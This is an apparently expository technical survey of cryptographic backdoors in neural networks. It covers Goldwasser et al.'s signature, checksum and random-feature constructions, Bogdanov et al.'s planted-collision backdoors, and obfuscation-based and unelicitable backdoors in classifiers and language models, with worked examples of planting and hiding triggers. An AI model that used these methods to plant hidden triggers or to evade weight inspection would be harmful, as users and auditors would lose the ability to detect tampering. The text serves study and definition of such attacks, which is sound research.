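The backdoor's designer can measure the distance ‖x − x′‖ as the number of entries that differ, the straight-line distance, or the largest change to any single entry. Backdoor also takes a security parameter n, the problem size. A larger n makes the backdoor harder to find or copy. The inputs must be longer than n.

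Activate serves as the trigger function T, but it requires the key. Its output may depend on x in any way but must stay within γ of x, so a small γ rules out replacing the whole input. The baseline is f's own answer to x, so if f wrongly denies a loan and Activate gets it approved, the backdoor has worked even though the new answer is correct. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* restates the definition with the honest model's answer as the baseline. Under that version, Activate can return the input unchanged and still meet the condition wherever the backdoored and honest models already disagree.

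For regression, where the output is a number between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target ŷ of −1 or 1. The output of f on x′ must be within β of ŷ. If β = 0.1 and ŷ = 1, the output must be at least 0.9.

The definition so far does not require the backdoor to be hidden. In a two-class version of the stop-sign attack, Activate could add the yellow square to the image without using its key. If S contained only the stop signs on which this works, and γ allowed a change as large as the square, the attack would satisfy the definition.

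### Undetectable compared with a named training algorithm

The secrecy condition compares Backdoor with a particular honest training algorithm, Train. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, whatever the data distribution, an examiner cannot tell the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. Let f₀ be a classifier from Train. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three versions by what the examiner can see:

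- With statistic access, the examiner sees only averages over the data, such as accuracy. Each average has the form E[q(f(X), Y)], where q is a function of the prediction and the true label. For every q in a chosen class, the averages for f and f₀ may differ by at most a fixed ε.
- With black-box access, an efficient examiner can submit inputs and see the answers. Its probability of answering 1 may differ only negligibly between f and f₀.
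- With white-box access, an efficient examiner receives the full description of the classifier, including every weight. The difference must again be negligible.

The user in the BadNets scenario has statistic access. The yellow-square backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, so it is undetectable to her at ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 0.005. With the bomb trigger, she would have seen a larger difference by checking only speed-limit signs, where accuracy differed by 12 points. If a third of all signs were speed-limit signs, the share of all signs that are correctly classified speed-limit signs would differ by 4 points.

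### A checksum on nine inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues first build a simple backdoor that an attacker can add to any network N. The attacker divides the d input entries into n groups and draws a random string v of n bits. A small circuit computes a parity for each group, which is 1 if the number of zero or positive entries is odd and 0 if it is even. If the n parities match v, the checksum passes and the altered network N′ outputs the sign of one input entry, whose position is fixed in advance. Otherwise, N′ outputs N(x). The checksum and the switch between outputs are Boolean circuits, and any such circuit can be rewritten as a neural network.

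Suppose there are nine entries in three groups, v is (1, 1, 0), and the ninth entry sets the output. N denies a loan that the attacker wants approved.

| Group | Original entries | Parity | Required parity | Altered entries | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.6, −0.2, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −0.6, −0.2, 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.7, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4, 0.7, 0.1 | 0 |

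The original input fails the checksum because of group 1, so N′ gives the same answer as N. The attacker fixes group 1 by changing −0.3 to 0.3. He makes the last entry positive to get an approval, which breaks the parity of group 3, so he also changes 0.4 to −0.4. In total, three entries change sign, and all magnitudes stay the same. He never needs to change more than n + 1 entries, which is four here, so γ = n + 1 if distance is the number of changed entries. The backdoor works on every input, so S is the whole input space.

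Any given input matches exactly one of the eight possible strings v, so it passes by accident with probability 1/8. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as n = 2,048, which makes the probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and with this n the attacker would change at most 2,049 of them, or 1.4 percent.

That probability is over the random choice of v, not over the inputs. Raw pixel values are never negative, so with groups of three every image would have the parities (1, 1, 1). Every image would then set off the backdoor if v were (1, 1, 1), and none would for any other v. For such data, the attacker would have to use a different bit of each number, such as the least significant one.

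The checksum is already hidden from an examiner who can only submit inputs. Until a query passes the checksum, N′ answers exactly as N does, and the probability that any of q queries passes is at most q/2ⁿ, even if the examiner has unlimited computing time between queries. The weakness is that the same v is used both to check for the trigger and to create it. The altered input in the table has the parities (1, 1, 0), so anyone who knows the groups can read v from it and alter other inputs the same way. Anyone who reads the network can also find v. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* describes an even simpler case, in which the trigger is a password in the input's least significant bits and anyone who reads the model's code learns the password.

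### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme lets anyone check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Gen generates a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk, Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message, and Verify uses vk to accept or reject a message with its signature. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if an efficient forger who has vk and can request signatures on messages of her choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that she was not given. Such schemes exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist, and most of cryptography relies on that assumption.

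Goldwasser and colleagues treat an input of d bits as three parts (w, y, σ), where y is a single bit, σ has n bits and w is everything else. The backdoored model is

- f(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify accepts σ as a signature of (w, y), and
- f(w, y, σ) = f₀(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. Activate sets the bit y to 0 to get the answer 1, or to 1 to get the answer −1. It then signs (w, y) with sk and writes the signature into the last n bits of the input. At most n + 1 bits change, so the straight-line distance between the original and modified inputs is at most √(n + 1). With 512-bit signatures and 100,000-bit inputs, at most 513 bits change, or about half a percent of the input.

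The network contains the verification key vk, which is enough to recognize a triggered input but not to make one. Because the signature covers w, a signature copied from one loan application does not work on another.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put a signature check beside an image classifier. The attacker writes a message and its signature into the least significant bits of certain pixels. If the signature is valid, the network gives its top score to the class just before the true one. The message consists of a text the attacker chooses and the image's true label. Nothing in it depends on the rest of the picture, so as the attack is described, someone with one triggered image could copy the message and signature bits onto another image and the check would still pass. Ngo and colleagues claim that only the holder of the signing key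 can make triggered images, but this would be true only if the signed message covered the rest of the input, as w does in the original construction.

### Why queries find nothing and the weights may give it away

The models f and f₀ agree on every input that does not contain a valid signature. An efficient examiner that could tell them apart by queries would therefore have to submit an input with a valid signature. A forger could run this examiner, answer its queries with f₀, test each query with vk, and output the first valid message and signature. If the examiner succeeded with more than negligible probability, the forger would too, which contradicts unforgeability.

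The same argument covers an examiner who reads the weights but looks only for an input on which f and f₀ differ. The weights contain vk but not sk, so finding such an input would still require forging a signature. White-box undetectability requires more, because the examiner could detect the backdoor without finding a trigger if she saw that the network contains a signature check, which ordinary training would not produce. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check, so she can be certain that a backdoor exists and still be unable to use it. They show that a network only four layers deep can verify some signature schemes, which would look more natural inside a larger network, but they do not prove that this is undetectable. They do give a white-box undetectable construction for networks trained on random features.

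The result depends on which honest algorithm is used as Train. Ngo and colleagues also use signature checks as watermarks. Suppose a supplier attaches such a check to every network it sells, and its honest procedure is to destroy the signing key immediately. A dishonest employee keeps the key instead. The networks have exactly the same distribution either way, so this backdoor is white-box undetectable compared with the supplier's procedure. This holds even though anyone can see that ordinary training did not produce the check.

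### Non-replicability as a comparison of two worlds

A backdoor can be undetectable and still be easy to copy once someone has seen it work. To define non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues compare an observer in two situations. In the real world she has f and can ask Activate for triggered versions of inputs that she chooses, a polynomial number of times. In the ideal world she has only f. In both she tries to output a pair (x*, x̃*) at a distance of at most γ that f labels differently. In the real world x̃* must not be one of the triggered inputs she received. The backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient real-world observer there is an efficient ideal-world observer such that

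Pr(real-world observer succeeds) − Pr(ideal-world observer succeeds) is at most negligible.

The condition is comparative because the network may have adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor. An observer with only f might already find a suitable pair 90 percent of the time, so the definition cannot require that she never find one. It requires only that seeing triggered inputs does not improve her chances.

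For the signature construction, the ideal-world observer generates her own keys sk′ and vk′, replaces vk with vk′ in a copy of f, and runs the real-world observer on the copy. She can answer every request for a triggered input because she has sk′. By unforgeability, the x̃* that the real-world observer outputs contains no valid signature of its own. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the pair containing x̃* must also work on the original f.

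That step has a gap, because the rule against reusing triggered inputs applies only to the second member of the pair. The real-world observer can ask for a triggered version x̃₁ of an ordinary input x₁ and output the two in reverse order, as (x̃₁, x₁). She always succeeds, because the two inputs are close together, f labels them differently, and she did not receive x₁ from Activate. The ideal-world observer cannot do the same, because her x̃₁ has a signature that is valid only under vk′ and does nothing in f. If f is otherwise robust, the signature backdoor therefore fails the definition as worded. Forbidding received inputs in either position fixes both the definition and the proof. The restatement in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* has the same gap.

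The regression version has the opposite problem. In it, the observer also outputs a number y* and succeeds if f(x̃*) is within β of y*. She can run f on any input and output the result as y*, so she succeeds in both worlds and every backdoor counts as non-replicable. Both problems look like wording errors.

The checksum backdoor arguably passes the formal test for non-replicability, because an observer who can read v from the weights gains nothing by seeing triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless call it replicable.

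### What the definition excludes

Undetectability excludes triggers that are common in ordinary data. Suppose an honest network misclassifies 2 percent of inputs, and a backdoored one also misclassifies the 1 percent of inputs that contain the trigger. On 10,000 labeled examples, the honest network makes about 200 errors and the backdoored one about 300, a gap much larger than the chance variation of about 15. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that triggered inputs must have vanishing density in the data. The semantic backdoor that makes a network label green cars as birds is detectable for this reason, since an examiner can submit photographs of green cars.

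A fixed trigger, such as a yellow square, does not satisfy the definition even if it never occurs in ordinary data, because the definition covers every efficient examiner, including one programmed to paste that square onto its test images. So Backdoor must draw the trigger at random from more possibilities than an examiner could try. Randomizing only the position of a white 4-by-4 square is not enough, because the square has just 841 possible positions in a 32-by-32 image and an examiner can test them all.

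Backdoors that noticeably lower accuracy are also detectable. Ngo and colleagues propose an authentication system in which users must supply a valid signature to get correct predictions, and everyone else gets outputs from the verification circuit. The output depends on a secret key, but anyone who tests such a network without a signature will notice something unusual.

The definition does not require poisoned data. An attacker can add the signature check to a finished network without ever seeing the training set, so there are no altered examples for a defense to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning to fail the white-box condition in many cases, because existing defenses can detect its traces in a network's internal features. The definition also does not depend on why someone plants the backdoor, so an owner's signature watermark qualifies.

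### Honest training with an adversarial attack

The definition also includes a case in which nobody plants anything. Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their wording. Let Backdoor run Train and return the resulting classifier f, with a copy of f as the key. Their remarks explicitly allow the key to contain the model. Let Activate run a standard adversarial attack on f, such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each input number in the direction that increases the model's error while keeping it within a set distance of its original value. Let S be the inputs on which the attack changes f's answer.

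This pair meets each condition:

- The attack is efficient and stays within γ by construction.
- It flips f's answer on every input in S, by the choice of S.
- Backdoor and Train return classifiers with the same distribution, so the examiner's advantage is exactly zero, even with all the weights and unlimited computing time.
- The backdoor is non-replicable, because an ideal-world observer has f and can run the attack herself to answer any request that a real-world observer would make.

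S can reasonably depend on the trained network, since Goldwasser and colleagues also need some leeway because their random-feature construction works only with overwhelming probability. On a stricter reading, S must be fixed before training. The inputs on which an attack works vary from one trained network to another, so S would then contain only inputs on which the attack succeeds for every network that Train might return. Even this reading doesn't make the definition unsatisfiable, because it sets no minimum size for S and an empty set satisfies it.

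For ordinary networks, S is large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack reduced the accuracy of one honestly trained network from 92.7 to 0.8 percent, and that of a wider one from 95.2 to 3.5 percent. It therefore changed each network's answer on about 92 percent of the images. Training against the attack shrinks S but does not empty it. When the wider network was trained this way, the attack still reduced its accuracy from 87.3 to 45.8 percent. In the *VanillaBench* (2026) comparison, robustly trained CIFAR-10 models had clean accuracies of 82 to 94 percent and accuracies under attack of 27 to 64 percent, so each lost at least 18 percentage points.

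The table compares this pair with the earlier cases, taking ordinary training as Train.

| Case | Meets the basic definition | Hidden from queries | Hidden from a reader of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker fixed in advance | Yes, where the sticker works | No | No |
| Green cars in unmodified photographs | No, because nobody alters the input | No | No |
| Checksum with a random string | Yes | Yes | No |
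| Signature check, added by an attacker or an owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest training with an adversarial attack | Yes, where the attack works | Yes | Yes |

Goldwasser and colleagues do argue that their backdoors are unlike natural adversarial examples, and give four differences. None of these is a condition in the definition:

- A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor even if Train guarantees that there are no adversarial examples. This guarantee would indeed leave S empty in the case above, but the definition does not require Train to offer it.
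- Anyone can potentially exploit natural adversarial examples, but using a backdoor requires the secret key. The definition gives Activate a key without requiring that the same result be hard to achieve without it.
- A trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers used in training, even if someone verifies that he followed the prescribed algorithm. In the case above he has no need to manipulate anything.
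- Their backdoors need much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do. But γ is a free constant in the definition. If it is too small for an adversarial attack to work, S is empty, and if it is larger, the attack qualifies.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also calls backdoors closely related to universal adversarial perturbations. It notes that backdoor triggers can be much smaller and can switch the model to a different task, which an adversarial example achieved only by covering almost 90 percent of the image. These differences concern what an attacker can do with each, and they do little to define the boundary between them. Sun and colleagues, however, point out that a triggered input is formally an adversarial example of the poisoned classifier, since it is close to a clean input but gets the wrong label.

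The gap does not affect Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems. Their signature construction works on every input and for any training algorithm, including a perfectly robust one. When training is robust, the planted weakness is one that honest training would not have left, and the key is the only efficient way to exploit it. The gap matters when one uses the definition to decide what counts as a backdoor, because it then includes nearly every image classifier in ordinary use.

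The definition can exclude honest training by requiring that the key give its holder an ability that nobody else has. Honest training with an adversarial attack then no longer counts as a backdoor, because anyone with the weights can run the same attack. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, build this requirement into their own definition and observe that the 2022 paper never analyzes what an adversary without the key can do. This repair is better than requiring Backdoor to return different networks from Train. That requirement would also exclude honest training, but it fits awkwardly in a definition meant to make the two look alike. It would exclude the supplier's employee who kept the signing key as well, since his networks have the same distribution as the honest ones.

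## Backdoors that remain hidden when the weights are public

Anyone who reads the weights of a network with an added signature check can see the check, even though they cannot use it. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that adds nothing visible to the network. The trainer uses honest data and the honest training algorithm, and cheats only in how he draws the random numbers that the algorithm needs.

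### Random features with a secret direction

The honest algorithm trains a network with one hidden layer of random Fourier features. Each of the m neurons in that layer computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

where ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies matching entries of g and the input x and adds up the results. The trainer draws the d entries of g from the standard normal distribution and b uniformly between 0 and 1, and then leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the output weights w₁, …, w_m. The network's answer is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

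A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of d numbers, the backdoor key bk. He then draws each g so that ⟨g, bk⟩ falls almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, for example at 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, he adds bk to the input. This changes the angle inside the cosine by an odd multiple of π, here 7π, which reverses the cosine's sign and keeps its size. If ⟨g, x⟩ + b was 0.1, the feature goes from cos(0.2π) = 0.81 to cos(7.2π) = −0.81. With an ordinary g for which ⟨g, bk⟩ is 3.2, it would go to cos(6.6π) = −0.31.

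Every feature changes sign at once, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The rest of the training can therefore be done honestly, and it can even include a method that makes the output weights robust to adversarial examples.

The reversal is inexact because ⟨g, bk⟩ differs from the halfway point by a tiny amount. This matters only for inputs whose weighted sum is close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no such inputs exist, and note that if some do, the backdoor still works on the rest.

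The attacker can make the key small. For any whole number c they choose, the key has d^(1/c) nonzero entries and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)). With d = 10,000 and c = 4, that means ten nonzero entries and a length of about 6.3. To get this key, the attacker tampers with only ten randomly chosen entries of each g and draws the others honestly.

### Why a reader of the weights cannot find the direction

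Untampered vectors g form a round cloud in d-dimensional space. Tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to bk, a distribution known as "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows bk can compute ⟨g, bk⟩ for every neuron and see that all the results end in almost exactly .5. Detecting the tampering without bk requires finding the one direction in which the layers show.

The claim that this is infeasible depends on the assumption that at least one of two lattice problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm. A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors. The first problem is to decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given length or longer than a polynomial multiple of that length. The second is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a polynomial factor of the shortest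 possible. Much of the cryptography intended to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues build on a 2021 proof by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang that detecting a closely related hidden pattern in normally distributed vectors is as hard as these lattice problems.

An efficient algorithm that could distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones would break the lattice assumption. Given vectors g of unknown origin, one could run the honest training on them, apply the algorithm to the resulting network, and learn from its output whether the vectors lie in layers.

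The backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden even if the user sees the training data and the random numbers as well as the weights, so proof that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm does not protect her. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that she supply the random numbers herself, or that several servers generate them jointly so that a dishonest server cannot control the result.

### What the key is worth

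Because Activate only adds bk to the input, anyone who has both an input and its triggered version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. In the bank example, a customer who compared his original loan application with the altered one could sell the same service to others. Signature-based backdoors prevent this, but the signature check is visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

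Bogdanov and colleagues raise the more basic objection that someone with the weights but no key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key's holder can. They credit the point to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and give no proof, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. In the example above, bk changes ten entries by about 2 each. Adding just 1 to a single entry of x shifts each feature's angle by 2π times a standard normal number, which scatters the angles almost evenly around the circle. Unless the training data contained inputs close to the altered one, the new weighted sum is nearly unrelated to the old one, and its sign should differ about half the time. Someone without the key could try a few entries in turn and find a smaller change than bk that reverses the answer.

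If the objection is right, the undetectability theorem still holds, but knowing the backdoor's secret gives no advantage. The backdoor would then also meet the formal definition of non-replicability, as the checksum arguably does, although a single use can expose the key.

### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues make the holder's advantage part of their definition. A statistically undetectable backdoor consists of three efficient algorithms. ModelGen returns an honest network F. BackdoorGen returns a network F̂ and a key bk. Activate uses the key to turn an input x, a list of n whole numbers, into another input x′. The algorithms must meet three conditions:

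- **Statistical undetectability:** the total variation distance between the full descriptions of F and F̂, including all weights, tends to 0 as n grows.
- **Collision generation:** for every x, Activate returns an x′ different from x such that ‖F̂(x′) − F̂(x)‖ ≤ δ₀. The largest entry of x′, ignoring signs, may exceed that of x by at most 1.
- **Collision resistance:** an efficient algorithm that has F̂ but not the key has only a negligible probability of finding two different inputs, with entries between −B and B, whose outputs lie within δ₁ of each other.

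The strength of a backdoor is δ₁/δ₀, and the backdoor is meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1. If the holder can bring two outputs to within δ₀ = 0.001 of each other and nobody else can get any two closer than δ₁ = 1, the strength is 1,000. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength of the random-feature backdoor below 1.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It limits how well any examiner can tell the distributions apart, even with unlimited computing time. If the distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored networks is 0.1 and half of all networks have backdoors, no test can classify networks correctly more than 55 percent of the time.

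### Planting a collision

Bogdanov and colleagues construct such backdoors for networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m-by-n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, with m smaller than n. Training does not change A.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that the distance between two outputs is always between α and β times the distance between the corresponding inputs to those layers. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
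- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

They defend these assumptions as reasonable. Random compressing matrices are a standard way to shorten data while roughly preserving distances, and researchers sometimes enforce a limit on β to make networks more robust. The lower limit α is less common, and it rules out any later layer that shortens its input, such as the final layer of a typical classifier. It is there to ensure that all the collisions come from the first layer, where the security proof applies.

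The attacker draws a random list z of n entries, each 1 or −1. He then draws the rows of A from the normal distribution, conditioned on every entry of Az being very close to zero. The key is z, and Activate returns x + z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z.

For example, suppose A has the single row (0.9, 0.4, −1.1, −0.6) and z = (1, −1, 1, −1). Then Az = 0.9 − 0.4 − 1.1 + 0.6 = 0. Adding z to the input (5, 2, 7, 3) gives (6, 1, 8, 2), and A maps both to −4.2.

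Tampering with A in this way hardly changes its distribution, because honest matrices have such lists too. With m = 10 and n = 100, the entries of Az have size about 10 for a typical list z, but on average about 1,260 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists bring all ten entries below 0.025 in absolute value. The attacker's procedure produces each matrix with a probability proportional to the number of suitable lists it has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little between matrices if m is small compared with n, so the tampered distribution stays close to the honest one.

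Finding a suitable z for a given A is much harder than choosing z first and drawing A to fit. Under a lattice assumption like the one above, no efficient algorithm can make all the entries of Az nearly as small as the attacker can.

### The two bounds and an example

Bogdanov and colleagues' main theorem states that any efficient training algorithm whose networks meet the three constraints has a backdoored version. Up to logarithmic factors, and with the second bound depending on the lattice assumption,

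- the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks is at most √(m/n), and
- the backdoor strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion).

The more the first layer compresses its input, the stronger and better hidden the backdoor is. Distortion weakens the guarantee, and it can build up with every layer. For a network with d layers, the theorem gives a strength of at least

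a^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1))

times a constant, for any ε > 0. Here a is the factor by which the activation function multiplies negative numbers, while leaving positive ones unchanged. γ limits how unevenly each later weight matrix may stretch its inputs, and γ = 1 means that it stretches them equally in all directions.

To illustrate the theorem, Bogdanov and colleagues set m = √n and d = n^(1/4), with a at least 1/100 and γ at most 2^(n^(1/5)). The strength then grows exponentially in √n. The table gives the resulting values for two input sizes, with a = 1/100 and ε = 1/2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

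| | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first matrix, m | 100 | 10,000 |
| Layers, d | 10 | 100 |
| Distance, √(m/n) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Strength if γ = 1 | 10⁶ | 10²⁸⁰² |
| Strength if γ is at its limit | 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹⁶¹⁶ |

With 10,000 inputs, the theorem guarantees a strong backdoor if the later layers are well behaved, but it guarantees nothing if they are as uneven as the setting allows. The exponential growth dominates only for larger inputs.

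### Undetectable by a weaker standard

Bogdanov and colleagues' statistical condition is stricter than Goldwasser and colleagues' computational one in that it covers examiners with unlimited computing time. It is looser in that it requires only that the examiner's advantage tend to zero, while Goldwasser and colleagues require the advantage to be negligible. A distance of √(m/n) is not negligible, and with m = √n it shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/4).

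Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test that achieves this advantage up to a constant factor. The test sums the squares of A's entries. The expected total is mn for an honest matrix and almost m lower for a tampered one, because each row of a tampered matrix has nearly no component in the direction of z. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the expected totals are 1,000,000 and about 999,900, with a standard deviation of about 1,414, so the test has an advantage of about 3 percentage points.

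For a single network, that is hardly better than guessing. But if an examiner collected 1,000 independently generated networks from one supplier and added up the totals, the difference would be about 2.2 times the chance variation. This backdoor is therefore not white-box undetectable by Goldwasser and colleagues' definition.

### A small experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A simple classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89 percent accurate whether the frozen first layer, a 256-by-784 matrix, was honest or tampered with. Purely linear models reached at most 84 percent. The researchers then made the images grayer, so that no pixel would leave its permitted range, and added a scaled-up z. This lowered accuracy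 to about 86.5 percent. In the example they show, an ankle boot and its triggered version have much closer embeddings than two different ankle boots do.

This shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem gives little information about a network of this size. The ratio n/m is only about 3, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the bound on the strength is about 0.02 even with no distortion. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance for later work.

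They also tested how hard z is to find in a single matrix A with n = 100. For m = 10, 20 and 30, the planted z gave Az a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shortest lengths that three search algorithms found were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A fourth algorithm, designed for lattices, can find z when Az is extremely small, but rounding errors should make it fail for n above about 50.

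However, untampered matrices of this size almost never have a z that works as well as the planted one, so an examiner with unlimited time could identify the tampered matrices by trying every z. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer holds for such small values, but suggest that efficient examiners may still be unable to tell tampered matrices from untampered ones.

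### Collisions instead of wrong answers

Triggers in the earlier definitions change a network's answer, whereas this one changes every entry of the input but leaves the output almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues call such pairs of inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, and they call the familiar kind sensitivity-based.

Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, which requires f(x′) = −f(x), excludes this backdoor. The backdoor meets the definition with a trigger function and target mapping only trivially, because x′ keeps its correct label. If that definition counts only inputs whose label changes, it excludes the backdoor too. Adi and colleagues' trigger sets also exclude it, unless the output that x and x′ share is wrong for x′.

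A shared embedding often won't be wrong. Adding z to a photograph changes each pixel by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, and adding a large multiple of z makes it look noisy. A noisy picture of a boot is still a picture of a boot, so a network that gives the original and the noisy version the same embedding is arguably correct. The key also does not let its holder choose two different pictures and make their embeddings collide. Collisions are harmful where the embeddings should differ, for example in a system that compares them to check whether someone has altered a record. Bogdanov and colleagues mention false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems, and leave open whether similar methods could give an attacker other kinds of control.

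Definition 6 in their paper thus treats a backdoor as an ability that one party has and others lack, and the specific ability matters little. A definition that requires that a small change flip a label describes one such ability. The collision-based definition and the label-flipping definition each exclude cases that the other includes. For example, the collision-based definition leaves out the stop-sign attack.

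### Whether the answer is in the weights

The two constructions hide their backdoors in different senses. Tampered random features lie in layers along a secret direction. Honest features almost never lie in such layers when there are many more neurons than nonzero entries in the key. An examiner with unlimited time could therefore search every direction and determine from the weights whether a network is backdoored, but nobody can feasibly find this out.

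In Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, the weights don't reveal whether a backdoor was planted. Honest and backdoored training produce a typical matrix with almost the same probability, and an honest matrix also has lists z that cause collisions. If two suppliers deliver identical weights, but only one chose z before drawing the matrix, no examination of the files can show which one did, even with unlimited time. The difference is that one supplier has z. A definition that takes only the network as input must therefore classify both networks as backdoored or both as clean.

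Evidence of who holds a key must therefore come from outside the model. Someone can prove they hold a key by revealing z. Anyone can then run the network on z and on an input of all zeros, and check that the outputs are nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest this as a way to prove who trained a model. The proof works only once because it makes z public, but they expect that cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about z could make it reusable.

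A supplier without a key cannot prove his innocence in a similar way. The user can avoid the problem by randomly generating the first matrix herself, which is easy because training never changes it. If someone else has already trained the model, she has to rely on records of how the random numbers were generated, or trust the supplier.

### Obfuscated networks and unelicitable backdoors

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* hides a backdoor by applying indistinguishability obfuscation to the program that contains it. This technique rewrites programs so that if two equally long programs compute the same function, their rewritten versions are computationally indistinguishable. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that applying this guarantee naively is not enough, because a backdoored network and a clean one give different answers on triggered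 inputs and so don't compute the same function.

A pseudorandom generator can make it possible to hide a backdoor through obfuscation. The backdoored program runs the network but gives the attacker's answer if the generator, applied to certain bits of the input, outputs a fixed string y of 2n bits. If y is truly random, it is almost certainly not one of the generator's at most 2ⁿ outputs, so the extra instruction never takes effect. The program then computes the same function as the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. If y is instead the generator's output on a secret n-bit seed, the instruction works for anyone who has the seed, but efficient examiners cannot tell that y is not random.

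This argument covers far more kinds of network than the constructions with special first layers, and the paper extends the approach to language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits, and that current obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. The guarantee thus compares the backdoored network with a kind of honest network that nobody trains, and an ordinary network would look different from both.

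*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) uses another secrecy condition. A backdoor is unelicitable if a defender cannot trigger it, even with full access to the weights. The defender may still be able to tell that the backdoor exists, which undetectability rules out. The signature check, for example, is unelicitable, but someone reading the weights can detect it. The random-feature backdoor is undetectable, but if Bogdanov and colleagues' objection is right, anyone can find inputs that have the same effect as its trigger.

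### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from 2026 try to hide backdoors in the weights of ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* alters the fully connected layers at the end of a trained network. The attacker picks a secret random direction with few nonzero entries and optimizes a faint pattern that, when added to any image, pushes the network's internal features in that direction. The attacker then adds random noise and a random multiple of the secret direction to some columns of the weight matrix. Each altered layer passes the signal to a new secret direction in the next layer, and the last one raises the score of the target class.

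Detecting the extra component is an instance of sparse PCA, the problem of telling whether normally distributed samples vary slightly more in one unknown direction with few nonzero entries. Goldwasser and colleagues earlier used the same problem for a second white-box construction, with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The new paper's honest reference is the original network with only the noise added. The paper proves that, if the original network classifies every input by a large enough margin, the noise doesn't change any of its answers.

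The paper calls a classifier clean if it does its task and has no "attacker-planted trigger", and adds that this is "purely behavioral", so any network with the same answers is also clean. These two statements can conflict. Suppose an honestly trained network has a natural trigger, and an attacker deliberately trains a second network that gives the same answers on every input. The first network is clean because nobody planted its trigger. The second must then be clean too, even though an attacker planted its trigger.

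On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded between 93.5 and 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the architecture. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where random guessing has 0. Accuracy on clean images was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below that of the original network. A loss near 8.5 points is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the noise changes no answers, the reference networks are as accurate as the original, and an examiner could expose the backdoor by measuring accuracy. If the noise caused the loss, the reference networks answer differently from the original, and the argument that they are clean fails. The theorem describes what happens as layers get wider, so it can be true and still give little protection at these sizes.

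*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) builds its backdoor from directions in a network's internal features that the network learns in training. It reduces detection to distinguishing two unknown distributions of weights, which it conjectures is intractable in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the attack withstood several defenses in experiments, which is weaker evidence than a proof based on a lattice problem.

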